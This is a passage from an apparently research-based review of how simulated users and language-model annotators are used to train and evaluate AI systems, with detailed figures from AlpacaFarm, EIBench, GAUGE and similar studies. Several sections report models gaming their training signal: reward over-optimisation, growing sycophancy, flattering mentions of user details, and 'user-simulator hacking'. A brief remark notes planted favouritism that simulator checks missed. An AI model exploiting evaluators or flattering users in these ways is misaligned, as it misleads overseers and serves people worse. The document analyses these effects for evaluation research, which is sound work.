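Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On the harder walking task, the skip and equal teachers worked better than the oracle, whose labels were perfect. An experiment that used only the oracle would have made both algorithms look more dependable than they were. Because no people took part, the results show how sensitive the algorithms are to each labelling weakness but not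 how often real labellers have it.

The approach has also been used with language models. In *DxHF* (2025), a language model scores two texts for helpfulness from 0 to 1, and a formula like the stochastic teacher's turns the scores into a choice. A setting called rationality controls how often the higher-scoring text is chosen. The researcher has to choose that setting, and so decides in advance how inconsistent the simulated people will be.

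### AlpacaFarm and the missing decline

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared simulated and human labels over the whole process, from collecting choices to ranking the trained models. They first trained LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on 10,000 example answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers and simulated annotators both labelled these pairs, and the researchers trained further models on each set of labels. They then measured these models' win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 new instructions.

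GPT-4 with a single prompt seemed to annotate about as well as a person. It agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and a fourth person did so on 66%. Simulated labels cost $6 to $12 per thousand, compared with $300 for human labels.

However, GPT-4 was much more consistent than people. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as the share of labels that disagreed with the majority of three other labels for the same pair. This was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4. An agreement rate doesn't capture this difference, because an annotator that consistently disagrees with people on the same third of the pairs and one that often gives different labels for the same pair can both score 65%.

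When people supplied the labels and judged the outputs, win rates rose as optimisation got stronger and then fell, but with GPT-4 in both roles they kept rising. GPT-4 also rated best-of-1024 sampling much higher than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO, which had a win rate of 55.1% against Davinci003, compared with 50.7% for best-of-1024. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 would have chosen the method people liked less and optimised for too long.

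Using GPT-4 in both roles may also have hidden a decline in how people would rate the models. If a model drifted from human preferences towards GPT-4's, its ratings from GPT-4 would keep rising. Ruling this out would have required people to judge the same models at several stages of training.

### Thirteen annotators and a coin

To bring back the decline, Dubois and colleagues made the labels less consistent in two ways. They replaced the single annotator with a pool of 13, built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 with different prompts. Two of the GPT-4 annotators had instructions to prefer long or short answers. They also flipped 25% of the training labels by sending half of the pairs to the pool and labeling the rest at random, since half of the random labels would be wrong.

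With these labels, win rates rose and then fell, as they did with human labels. Most of this over-optimisation came from the flips. Flipping labels from the single GPT-4 prompt produced some over-optimisation, while the pool without flips produced none. The decline was strongest when the pool and the flips were combined.

Flips of this kind don't change which answer wins on average, but they make the lead harder to see. If a share $p$ of labels favours the better answer, flipping a quarter of them leaves

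$$0.75p+0.25(1-p)=0.25+0.5p.$$

With the flips, a lead of 80% to 20% becomes 65% to 35%. This halves the lead, so the reward model needs at least four times as many labels to estimate it equally well. The 10,000 noisy labels therefore held no more information than about 2,500 clean ones, and a reward model trained on less information makes more errors for optimisation to exploit.

Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. They did not base it on measurements of people. That the simulator reproduces over-optimisation is therefore only weak evidence that its labels vary in the way people's do.

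The flipped labels were also less consistent than human ones, with a variability of 0.43 compared with 0.35. A simple model shows how much noise would have matched people. Suppose that each pair has one usual answer and each label independently departs from it with probability $f$. The majority of three labels is then wrong with probability $q=3f^2-2f^3$, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority with probability

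$$f(1-q)+(1-f)q.$$

Without flips, the pool's variability was 0.26, which implies that $f$ was about 0.20. Flipping 25% of the labels raises $f$ to 0.35 and the predicted variability to 0.43, which matches the measured figure. On the same model, flipping about 12% would have matched the human variability of 0.35. But even flipping 17.5%, which should give a variability of about 0.39, did not produce over-optimisation.

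Human labels led to over-optimisation with less disagreement than the simulator seems to have needed. The model is crude, because people surely find some pairs harder than others. But the result suggests that the flips were partly substituting for some other property of human labels, such as systematic errors that a reward model learns and PPO then exploits.

### What a rank correlation of 0.98 conceals

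Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings. Ten systems had both kinds of win rate, and only two neighbouring pairs swapped places. Some of the other systems were easy to rank because the ten ranged from untrained LLaMA, which people preferred to Davinci003 only 6.5% of the time, to GPT-4, which they preferred 69.8% of the time. The correlation was 0.94 for the six systems the researchers trained themselves.

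One of the swaps in rank hides a large error. With simulated annotators, ChatGPT led PPO by 14.6 points, with a win rate of 61.4% to 46.8%. With people, PPO led by 2.2 points, at 55.1% to 52.9%. The human lead is small enough to be chance, so it is uncertain which model people prefer. But the two gaps differ by 16.8 points, nearly five times the standard error, and a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of that difference.

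Part of the discrepancy comes from the simulated annotators. ChatGPT's answers were the same in both comparisons, but simulated annotators gave it a win rate 8.5 points higher than people did. Their win rate for GPT-4 was also higher, by 9.2 points. Most of the simulated annotators ran on these two models, so they may have preferred answers like their own, a bias that Dubois and colleagues acknowledge. The rest of the discrepancy is harder to attribute, because one PPO model was trained on simulated labels and the other on human labels.

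For a researcher choosing a training method, the gain over the starting model matters more than the position of ChatGPT:

| Training method | Gain with simulated labels and judges (points) | Gain with human labels and judges (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration (training on best-of-n answers) | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Training on 52,000 example answers instead of 10,000 | +2.5 | −3.6 |
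| Binary FeedME (further training on the preferred answers) | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The simulation estimated PPO's gain accurately and put the methods in the correct order. It overestimated the gains of the other four, although each gain has a standard error of about 2.4 points. All five human gains also depend on the same measurement of the starting model, so if that measurement was too high by chance, all five would be too low.

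The ranking also leaves out Quark and binary reward conditioning, which Dubois and colleagues dropped before the human evaluation because both did poorly in development with the simulator. The correlation therefore cannot show whether people would have liked either method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model, tied with PPO in the simulation but has no human result for comparison.

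Simulated labels can rank methods correctly and still lead to the wrong settings. PPO's penalty for moving away from the original model had to be ten times as strong with human labels (0.02) as with simulated ones (0.002). A team that chose PPO in simulation would still have to tune it on human labels.

### Better predictions, worse models

The noisy annotators were better than GPT-4 at predicting what would happen with human labels, but worse at training a model that people liked. Dubois and colleagues had people judge PPO models trained on three kinds of labels:

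| Labels used to train PPO | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Thirteen annotators with 25% flips | 43% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |

The model trained on noisy labels was no better than the starting model, although simulated judges had estimated a gain of 10.1 points from PPO on such labels. That estimate almost exactly matched the benefit of PPO on human labels, but it was wrong for the model actually trained on the noisy ones.

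The choice of simulator therefore depends on its purpose. Developers who want a good model without paying for human labels should prefer a simulator that labels consistently, because adding deliberate mistakes only removes information. Researchers who want to know how well a method works with human feedback need a simulator that makes the kinds of mistakes people make, even though the resulting models will be worse.

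### Why human disagreement is not a coin toss

Randomly flipping simulated labels reproduces the amount of disagreement but not its causes. The flips average out with enough labels, but when annotators share a preference, the reward model learns it more firmly as labels accumulate. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and PPO more than doubled the length of answers. The simulated annotators showed a similar preference, choosing the longer answer 64% of the time, but the flips did not cause it.

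Shuffling the order of answers turns some systematic errors into random ones. If an annotator favours whichever answer comes first, shuffling means the bias helps each answer equally often. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that errors favouring one position become equivalent to evenly spread label flips once the order is random. Flips are therefore a reasonable model of position bias, but not of a preference for length or flattery, since shuffling doesn't change what an answer contains.

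Disagreement also depends on the question. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models disagreed with existing human labels on 25% of objective pairs and 37% of subjective ones, while people working without language models disagreed on 19% and 24%. A single flip rate for all questions would therefore be too high for some and too low for others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a flip depend on the two answers, but still treats every flip as a corruption of one general human preference.

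*RLTHF* (2025) gives some support to the idea that many human labels are mistakes. The predictions of a reward model trained on human labels contradicted 25% of the labels in one well-known dataset and 20% in another. Training on the data with those labels reversed produced a better model than training on the original labels. But the 25% is not evidence for AlpacaFarm's flip rate, because the reversed labels were those that went against the general pattern, and they could include deliberate choices by people with unusual tastes as well as mistakes.

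People with unusual tastes should disagree in the same way each time, and there is evidence that annotators have stable habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used a classifier to identify which person had produced a set of annotations. The classifier did much better with groups of annotations than with single ones, which would not happen if people differed only by chance. However, the annotations included written explanations, so the classifier may have identified people partly by their writing.

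Suppose 70% of people always want a direct answer and 30% always want a cautious one. A reward model trained on everyone's choices will favour direct answers, and more labels will only make that result more certain. A simulator could reproduce the 70–30 split by flipping labels at random, but researchers couldn't use its labels to test a method for serving the minority, because random flips don't create consistent differences between people.

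No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated AlpacaFarm's central test with current models. A repeat would train models on human labels, on consistent simulated labels and on noisy simulated labels, then have people judge the results at several stages of optimisation. Researchers still add noise to simulated labels, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* flips 15% of them. It is unknown whether any such rate suits today's annotators and much stronger trained models.

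### Simulated people and personalised models

Recent work has tested something closely related, namely whether simulated people can evaluate models that adapt to individual users. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 people who had rated language models two years earlier. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- the original Llama 3.1 8B
- a version trained on everyone's earlier ratings
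- a version that also learned a separate adjustment for each person
- a Llama model prompted with a description of the person

GPT-4o then simulated each participant using that person's demographics, stated values and wishes for how AI should behave. It ranked the models after reading the participant's conversations in one condition, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

People preferred the individually trained model, followed by the one trained on pooled ratings, the original and the prompted model. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations, and its estimated strengths for the four models correlated with the human ones at 0.98. When it read the participants' conversations instead, the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.99, but it swapped the top two models. People's rankings did not clearly separate those two either.

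GPT-4o was much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer:

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average Kendall's correlation | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own ratings of the same conversations | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o after reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o after holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Random choice | 0 | 25% |

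The main benefit of personalisation in this experiment was also small. Individual training raised people's ratings by only 1.46 points out of 100 compared with training on pooled ratings. A simulator that can barely predict which model a person likes best is poorly suited to measuring a difference that depends on those preferences.

Position bias explains how the overall order could be right when so many individual rankings were wrong. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of trials and the one in the last position best in 7.2%. For people, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the positions, so the bias largely cancelled out in the totals but still distorted individual rankings. A personalised reward model trained on those rankings would learn a good deal of noise.

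Like people, the simulated participants preferred longer and more sycophantic answers. Training on human ratings had made the models more sycophantic, and both people and GPT-4o favored this. When a simulator shares a human bias, comparing its choices with people's can't reveal the bias, because both will favor the same flattering answers.

Simulated annotators can also reward personalisation that people don't value. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave five language models facts about real users and asked for personalised answers. Human annotators rated 54.6% of these answers no better than generic ones. As judges, all five models gave higher ratings than people did.

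Several open models, when used as judges, favoured answers that explicitly mentioned a personal fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". People showed almost no preference. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own answers also tended to reward them most as judges, though this pattern is tentative because only five models were compared. Training on a judge with this preference could easily teach a system to mention personal details without making its answers more useful.

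Reward models trained on the human ratings did little better, with a correlation of about 0.3, and the strongest language-model judge reached about 0.37. Zhang and colleagues consider both unreliable, but the three annotators also agreed only weakly with one another. Their ratings correlated at just 0.325 on average, so a fourth annotator's ratings could be expected to correlate with their combined rating at roughly 0.44, only a little higher than the strongest judge's. The annotators were also rating answers written for somebody else, and the users themselves might have disagreed with all three.

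Tests on real people's choices have found modest gains from personalisation. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reports a clear improvement for language-model judges and a slight one for trained reward models. One difficulty is that a choice rarely shows why the person made it. Someone may pick a film for its plot, its length or its lead actor, and the label would be the same in each case. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct a model's guesses about why they made their choices. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, these corrections helped to predict later choices. A simulated participant could also correct the guesses, but its corrections would describe the simulator's reasons, not the person's.

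## When a comparison between systems survives simulation

Most experiments with simulated people end by comparing one agent, prompt or training method with another. The simulation's errors cancel only if they are equal for both systems, and the more they differ, the more they distort the comparison.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

The simulated score of system $i$ can be written as

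$$S_i = H_i + c + d_i,$$

where $H_i$ is its score with people, $c$ is an error common to all the systems and $d_i$ is an error specific to that system. Subtracting one system's score from another's removes $c$:

$$S_A - S_B = (H_A - H_B) + (d_A - d_B).$$

In an invented example, agent A succeeds with 60% of real customers and agent B with 64%. Simulated customers are more patient, which adds 10 points to both scores. They also volunteer information that real customers often leave out. This adds another 8 points to A's score, because A seldom asks for missing information and guesses instead. A now leads by 78% to 74%, and a developer who trusted the simulation would release the worse agent.

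Running more simulations makes this mistake more likely:

| Runs per agent | Standard error of the difference | Chance that A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.3 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | Almost 100% |

With 200 runs each, a 4-point lead is smaller than its standard error, and a careful developer would call it a tie. With 10,000 runs each, the same lead is more than six times the standard error and looks certain. But the standard error measures only random variation between runs, and A's extra 8 points are not random. Only conversations with people can reveal them, though developers can use even a small human sample to correct a simulated lead.

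*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) measured how much of the error cancels in practice, using survey answers and comparing countries instead of systems. Six simulator models answered 60 questions as residents of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared the share choosing each option with the real share. All six simulators had 58% of the variance in the errors in common. Of that common part, 65% was also the same in every country, so it cancels in comparisons between countries.

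Even so, the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for a single country to 16.6 for a difference between two. Subtracting one country's score from another's cancels the error they share, but the remaining errors of both countries stay in the difference. If a share $q$ of the error variance cancels and the remaining errors are independent, the error variance of a difference is $2(1-q)$ times that of a single score. With $q = 0.65$, this ratio is 0.70, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller, almost exactly the reduction Zerhoudi found. If less than half of the variance cancelled, the difference would be less accurate than the scores it came from.

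More answers from the same simulators would have helped little. In a related analysis of average answers, random variation made up at most 9% of any simulator's mean squared error, and bias made up the rest. These results are for countries, not agents, and Zerhoudi says researchers still have to test whether a simulator's bias is similar enough across systems to cancel out.

### Simulators that favour their own model

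An obvious source of system-specific error is a simulator's bias toward the model it runs on. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) tests for this bias with a benchmark of how well models handle someone who is upset or wary. In one of its 213 test scenarios, a customer demands a refund after the deadline. The simulator model plays the customer and, after each reply, updates two numbers that track negative emotion and the state of the relationship. The final score is 0 if neither number has changed, 100 if both reach a preset success level, and −100 if both reach a preset failure level. Because the simulator is both the user and the rater, bias could enter through either role.

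Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models with Qwen3-Max as the simulator and again with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also had 42 people play the same roles. Each person talked to two anonymous models side by side and chose the better one, which gave 4,416 comparisons and a human ranking. These are the ranks of eight of the models:

| Model | Qwen3-Max as simulator | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
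| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13 | 8 | 12 |

Each simulator ranked itself eight places higher than the other simulator ranked it. The 13 other models scored 1.3 points higher on average under DeepSeek-V4-Pro than under Qwen3-Max, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself scored 8.9 points higher and Qwen3-Max 5.8 points lower. Allowing for the 1.3-point difference, each model gained about 7 points from being the simulator, when only 8 points separated first place from ninth under Qwen3-Max.

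A shift that large can occur without self-preference. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 9.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator than with Qwen3-Max, although it was neither of the simulators. The preference also didn't extend to other models in the same family, since the scores of the three other Qwen models shifted by about as much as those of models outside it.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) normally uses a Claude model as both simulated user and judge in its conversation tasks. Its developers reran three agents with GPT-5.4 in both roles, then with Gemini 3.1 Pro, counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 came first every time, but the agents' scores fell by different amounts. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the GPT-5.4 agent lost 13.1 points while the other two lost 25.0 on average. With Gemini in both roles, the Gemini agent lost slightly more than the others,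 7.9 points compared with 5.2 each.

Judges that only rate finished conversations can have the same bias. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, ran 25 agents from six providers through τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks with simulated customers, and had four language models rate the service. On a seven-point scale, the Claude Opus 4.8 judge favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points more than the GPT-5.5 judge did. But Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, found no sign that any of five models rated its own assistant too highly. The literature review in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes self-preference as real but small, uneven and mostly a matter of style. One study in the review found that rewriting both answers in the same style removed a third to a half of the effect. Another found that when questions had checkable answers, strong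 judges preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right.

The simplest precaution is never to use a simulator to rank the model it is built on. That doesn't guard against favouritism from other causes. Hengguang Zhou et al. deliberately planted such favouritism and found that four existing sets of simulator checks missed it.

### Errors that different simulators share

With the simulators' own models removed, the two EIBench rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Their correlations with the human ranking were lower, at 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This suggests that the simulators made some of the same mistakes about the same models.

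Both simulators underrated Gemini 3 Flash and overrated Kimi-K2.6, enough to score Kimi higher. The human ratings imply that people would choose Gemini over Kimi about two times in three. Models averaged nearly 600 human comparisons each, so chance is an unlikely explanation. After reading some of the conversations, Zhu and colleagues suspect that people liked how Gemini spoke as if it and the user were on the same side. Kimi sometimes slipped into an inner monologue mid-reply, which several annotators found unnatural.

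A developer who repeated the comparison with a second simulator would have been reassured to see the same order, with Kimi still ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. In a similar case in *GAUGE*, the Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judges both put three OpenAI agents on top. But by τ²-bench's own check of whether the task was done, two of those agents came seventh and ninth, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first. Opus 4.8 made this mistake despite its bias towards Claude.

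Disagreement between simulators can still expose errors that they don't share. In Zerhoudi's survey data, it flagged wrong differences between countries better than wrong figures for a single country. Sending the most disputed fifth of the differences to people would have helped a little, reducing the share with an error above 10 points from 63.7% to 54.8% among the comparisons that the data could settle. The data couldn't settle about half of the comparisons left to the simulators.

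### Agents that benefit from cooperative users

In the invented example, agent A gained because its customers volunteered information it should have asked for. To measure this effect, researchers would have to vary how readily simulated users give information, keep everything else the same, and test several agents with those users and with people. None of the studies that rank several systems has done this.

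The closest evidence comes from the tests of proactive assistants described earlier, which varied how readily the simulated user accepted help. Replacing a choosy user with a permissive one raised the best assistant's score by about 20 points more than the worst assistant's. But *Proactive Agent Research Environment* also reports that the four assistants kept the same order under all three user models. The permissive user helped the better assistants most, which widened the real gaps. An error that affects systems differently reverses their order only if it favours the weaker system by more than the real gap.

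Bodhwani and colleagues made their simulated customers harder to deal with in another way, by replacing the default customer with six personas, including an impatient, a distracted and a sceptical one. Across 12 configurations of one agent, the average success rate fell from 47% to 27%, and the rankings before and after the change correlated at 0.83. Four of the configurations were deliberately crippled and easy to rank last, so this correlation must understate how much the order of the eight working ones changed. The personas changed the customers' tone and patience but not the facts they were given, so this doesn't test early disclosure directly.

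### Systems tuned against the simulator

Training gives a system the chance to learn what one particular simulator likes. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and then tested them with both simulators:

| Model | Score with Qwen3-Max (used in training) | Score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | −22.4 | −23.7 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 22.4 | 16.6 |
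| Qwen3-32B before training | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 28.7 | 18.9 |

The trained 32B model beat all 15 models on the leaderboard with the training simulator, but it would have come eighth with the other simulator. Only about half of its 25-point gain carried over to the other simulator, while the 8B model kept 90% of its gain. Both models had clearly learned something that raised their scores with both simulators. It is unknown whether people would value it, because the human comparisons didn't include the trained models.

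*LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this problem "user-simulator hacking". In its experiment, one agent trained with a low-temperature simulated user and another with a high-temperature one. The first agent earned higher rewards during training, and did so sooner. In later tests, which included an unfamiliar simulator model, its performance deteriorated while the other agent's held up.

A smaller experiment was inconclusive. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter simulated user and another with a 120-billion-parameter one. After four passes through the training data, each agent outscored the other when tested with the simulated user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, the pattern had disappeared. The experiment had only 34 test tasks and one training run per agent, and repeated evaluations of the same agent varied by 2.9 to 9.5 points,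 so even the early pattern could be due to chance.

Training against a simulator can also teach an agent skills that transfer well to other simulators. Phan and colleagues trained some agents with their specialised simulator, MIMESIS-9B, and others with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents did better with all nine user models that neither group had trained with. This rules out the possibility that their advantage depends on one simulator, but because all nine were language models, it may still depend on behaviour that language models share.

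### Ceiling effects

Near the top of a scale, the same cause of error can shift different systems' scores by different amounts. Suppose simulated customers are more patient than people, and this prevents half of all failures. An agent that succeeds with 80% of people then scores 90%, and one that succeeds with 90% scores 95%. The errors are 10 and 5 points, so the gap between the agents shrinks from 10 points to 5. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.2 times as many runs, even though scores vary less near 100%.

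Compressing the scores doesn't by itself change how systems rank, but it means a smaller system-specific error can reverse the ranking. Dou and colleagues used their best simulator to rate 18 assistants on helping people write documents, and 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10. Choosing among those 17 would mean relying on differences of a few hundredths of a point, which a slight bias toward one assistant's style could easily outweigh.

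The scores don't have to be close to the maximum for this to happen. In *GAUGE*, the agents' checked success rates varied about as much on airline tasks as on retail tasks, but two of the judges used a range of ratings less than half as wide for the airline tasks. The main judge's rank correlation with checked success was 0.95 for retail and 0.80 for airline, and Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrower range of ratings.

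### Nine assistants rated by people and simulators

Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. Some people chose a difficult maths problem and asked the assistant to tutor them, and others asked it to help write an email, a blog post or a story. The conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, and each person then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in conversations with the same assistants, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated them.

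With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o was wordy and polite. Its tutoring messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for people. Dou and colleagues then gave it a profile of each real person, covering what the person knew or wanted and how they wrote and interacted. They tried different combinations of these details and found that interaction style alone worked best for tutoring and a full profile for documents. Their main results compare ratings over 27 groups, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or for each of three document types. They also report correlations over the nine assistants themselves:

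| Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 27 groups, no profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 27 groups, best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants, no profile | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Nine assistants, best profile | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The main reported gain from profiles is on the 27 groups, where a simulator can score well partly by predicting which problems or documents lead to poor ratings. That doesn't help anyone choose an assistant. With the best profile, the simulator ranked the nine assistants slightly less accurately than with no profile in tutoring and slightly more accurately in documents, but neither change means much with only nine systems.

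The profiles may also have contained clues about the assistants. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the person's real conversation and could mention frustration or repeated requests for help. If a bad assistant caused the frustration, a simulator that imitates that frustration will tend to reproduce the bad rating. When Dou and colleagues ranked the 18 assistants, they avoided this problem by using the same set of profiles for every assistant. But most of those assistants had no human ratings, so the ranking's accuracy is unknown.

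The two tasks gave such different results mainly because the assistants differed more in tutoring than in the document task. In tutoring, the average human ratings ran from 5.6 to 8.4. In the document task, seven of the nine assistants averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, and only two older Phi-3 models scored lower. People can't have ranked those seven reliably, because when two people worked on the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. A correlation of 0.37 with such an uncertain ranking is weak evidence of whether the simulator is accurate.

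The document results would have looked excellent under Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of the ranks. It was 0.93 for the same nine assistants and the same profile. The two Phi-3 models probably account for most of that, since a simulator could achieve a very high correlation just by giving those two low ratings, without distinguishing among the other seven.

### Why a high correlation says little about close systems

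Suppose that a group of systems have real scores with a standard deviation of $\sigma_H$, and that a simulator's system-specific errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_d$ and are unrelated to the real scores. The correlation between simulated and real scores is then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_H}{\sqrt{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_d^2}}.$$

If the specific errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the systems have one of 15, the correlation is 0.98. If the same simulator rates a closer group of systems, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation drops to 0.71, even though the simulator is no worse. A correlation depends as much on which systems the researchers chose as on the simulator. AlpacaFarm's 0.98 came from systems as far apart as untrained LLaMA and GPT-4, so it doesn't carry over to comparing two similar models.

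For two particular systems, the chance of a reversal depends on the real gap between them. If the specific errors are normally distributed, the simulator with the 0.98 correlation will put them in the wrong order this often, however many runs it does:

| Real gap | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 20 points | Almost zero |
| 10 points | 1% |
| 4 points | 17% |
| 2 points | 32% |

The results of *GAUGE* follow this pattern closely. Across all 25 agents, whose checked success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, the main judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by checked success. The judge preferred the worse agent in 0.9% of pairs whose success rates differed by at least 10 points, 31% of pairs that differed by less than 10, and 45% of pairs that differed by less than 5, which is close to random guessing. Among the 11 best agents, the four judges' correlations with checked success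 were between 0.25 and 0.51, too low to rule out chance with so few agents.

Averaging the four judges left the error rate for close pairs at exactly 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. The error rate fell when Bodhwani and colleagues let the judge abstain on any pair whose ratings differed by no more than sampling noise. It then ranked between a third and a half of the close pairs and got 14.8% of those wrong.

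The comparison is a limited guide to simulated users. It checks simulated ratings against a program's assessment of the same simulated conversations, so it can't show whether a simulated customer was too helpful to one agent. Some of the reversals are also harmless, because most of the success rates have standard errors of 3 or 4 points and an agent that looks 2 points worse may actually be better.

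EIBench, which includes human annotators, shows the same pattern. With Qwen3-Max excluded, the simulator's ranking and the human ranking have the same nine models at the top of the remaining 14. Within those nine, the correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published ranks, is only 0.35, compared with 0.82 for all 14. Most of the overall agreement comes from separating the good models from the weak ones.

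### When simulated rankings can be trusted

Separating good systems from weak ones is useful in itself. A developer testing 20 prompts can reasonably use simulated customers to discard the worst 15. Clearly different systems also tend to keep the same order when the simulator changes. When Bodhwani and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5.4 as the customer for all 25 agents, the correlation between the judge's ratings and checked success fell from 0.94 to 0.93. In Kirk and colleagues' tests of personalised models, simulated participants who held their own conversations ranked all four models in the same order as people did.

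Search engines provide more evidence, although simulations there are usually checked against expert judgements of which documents are relevant, not the verdict of live users. *SimEval-IR* (2026) ranked ten retrieval systems on four collections of searches. Three kinds of simulated user that took relevance into account reached a Kendall correlation of at least 0.77 every time, so at most 5 of the 45 pairs were in the wrong order. A simulator that used only a result's position on the page mostly did no better than chance. The best system stayed first whichever other system the researchers left out.

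*AutoSim* (2026) shows how imprecise such figures can be. Its simulated users ranked 12 conversational search systems, and their ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with one based on judgements from the US standards institute NIST. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 0.90, which means the simulator might put anywhere from 65% to 95% of pairs in the right order. A developer would treat a simulator at the bottom of that range very differently from one at the top, but a test with 12 systems is too small to distinguish them.

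### What a study with one agent can't test

Many of the best comparisons between simulated and real users involve a single agent. Such a study measures $S - H = c + d$ but can't separate $c$ from $d$. Xuhui Zhou et al. found that some simulated customers raised the success rate of their GPT-5.2 agent by up to 14 points, but the data don't show whether other agents would gain as much. If every agent gained 14 points, the simulator would still rank them perfectly, but if the others gained nothing, it could rank GPT-5.2 above agents that serve people much better.

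Their test with a second agent doesn't settle the matter, because it ranked simulators, not agents, and no people talked to that agent.

The same limit applies to *Lost in Simulation*, where Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent, changed the simulator, and found a spread of almost 9 points. They also suggest that results may be more stable when the agent and the simulated user run on similar models. To test that, they would have needed at least one more agent, run with both similar and different simulators.

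Testing two agents with people reveals one difference between specific errors, $d_A - d_B$. Estimating how large such differences usually are requires testing several agents with people, which is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real 4-point gap in the invented example, researchers would need about 2,300 human conversations per agent. At the $5 to $7 per conversation that Dou and colleagues paid, comparing just those two agents would cost about $25,000 to $30,000.

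## Whether a simulator that resembles people gives the right results

Few researchers can afford to test several agents with people at those prices. Checking whether a simulator talks and acts like a person costs less because it requires only transcripts, but relying on this check means assuming that a lifelike simulator gives accurate results. Kantharuban and Mueller tested that assumption against human data and found that it was often wrong.

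### Two kinds of check

Behavioural resemblance is how closely a simulator's messages and actions match those of real people. Researchers may ask a judge to tell real conversations from simulated ones, or have the simulator imitate one person and compare the result with what that person wrote. They may also compare whole groups, for example with the divergence between populations described earlier, to see whether simulated users cover the range of behaviour seen in real ones.

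Outcome agreement is how closely the system's successes and failures with simulated users match those with real people. Matching the overall success rate is easiest. Getting the system to fail on the same tasks is harder, and getting it to fail for the same reasons is harder still.

| Question | Human data needed |
|---|---|
| Can a judge tell real from simulated conversations? | Conversations from a similar setting |
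| Does the simulator resemble a particular person? | That person's conversations, some of them kept for the test |
| Do simulated users cover the range of real ones? | Conversations by many people |
| Does the system succeed equally often? | People using the same system on the same tasks, and a rule for success |
| Does it fail on the same tasks? | The same, with several people per task |
| Does it fail for the same reasons? | The same, with a cause assigned to each failure |

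Researchers can often use old transcripts, such as those in WildChat, to check whether a simulator resembles people. To check whether it gives the right results, they usually need new data for each new agent, because each will make different mistakes.

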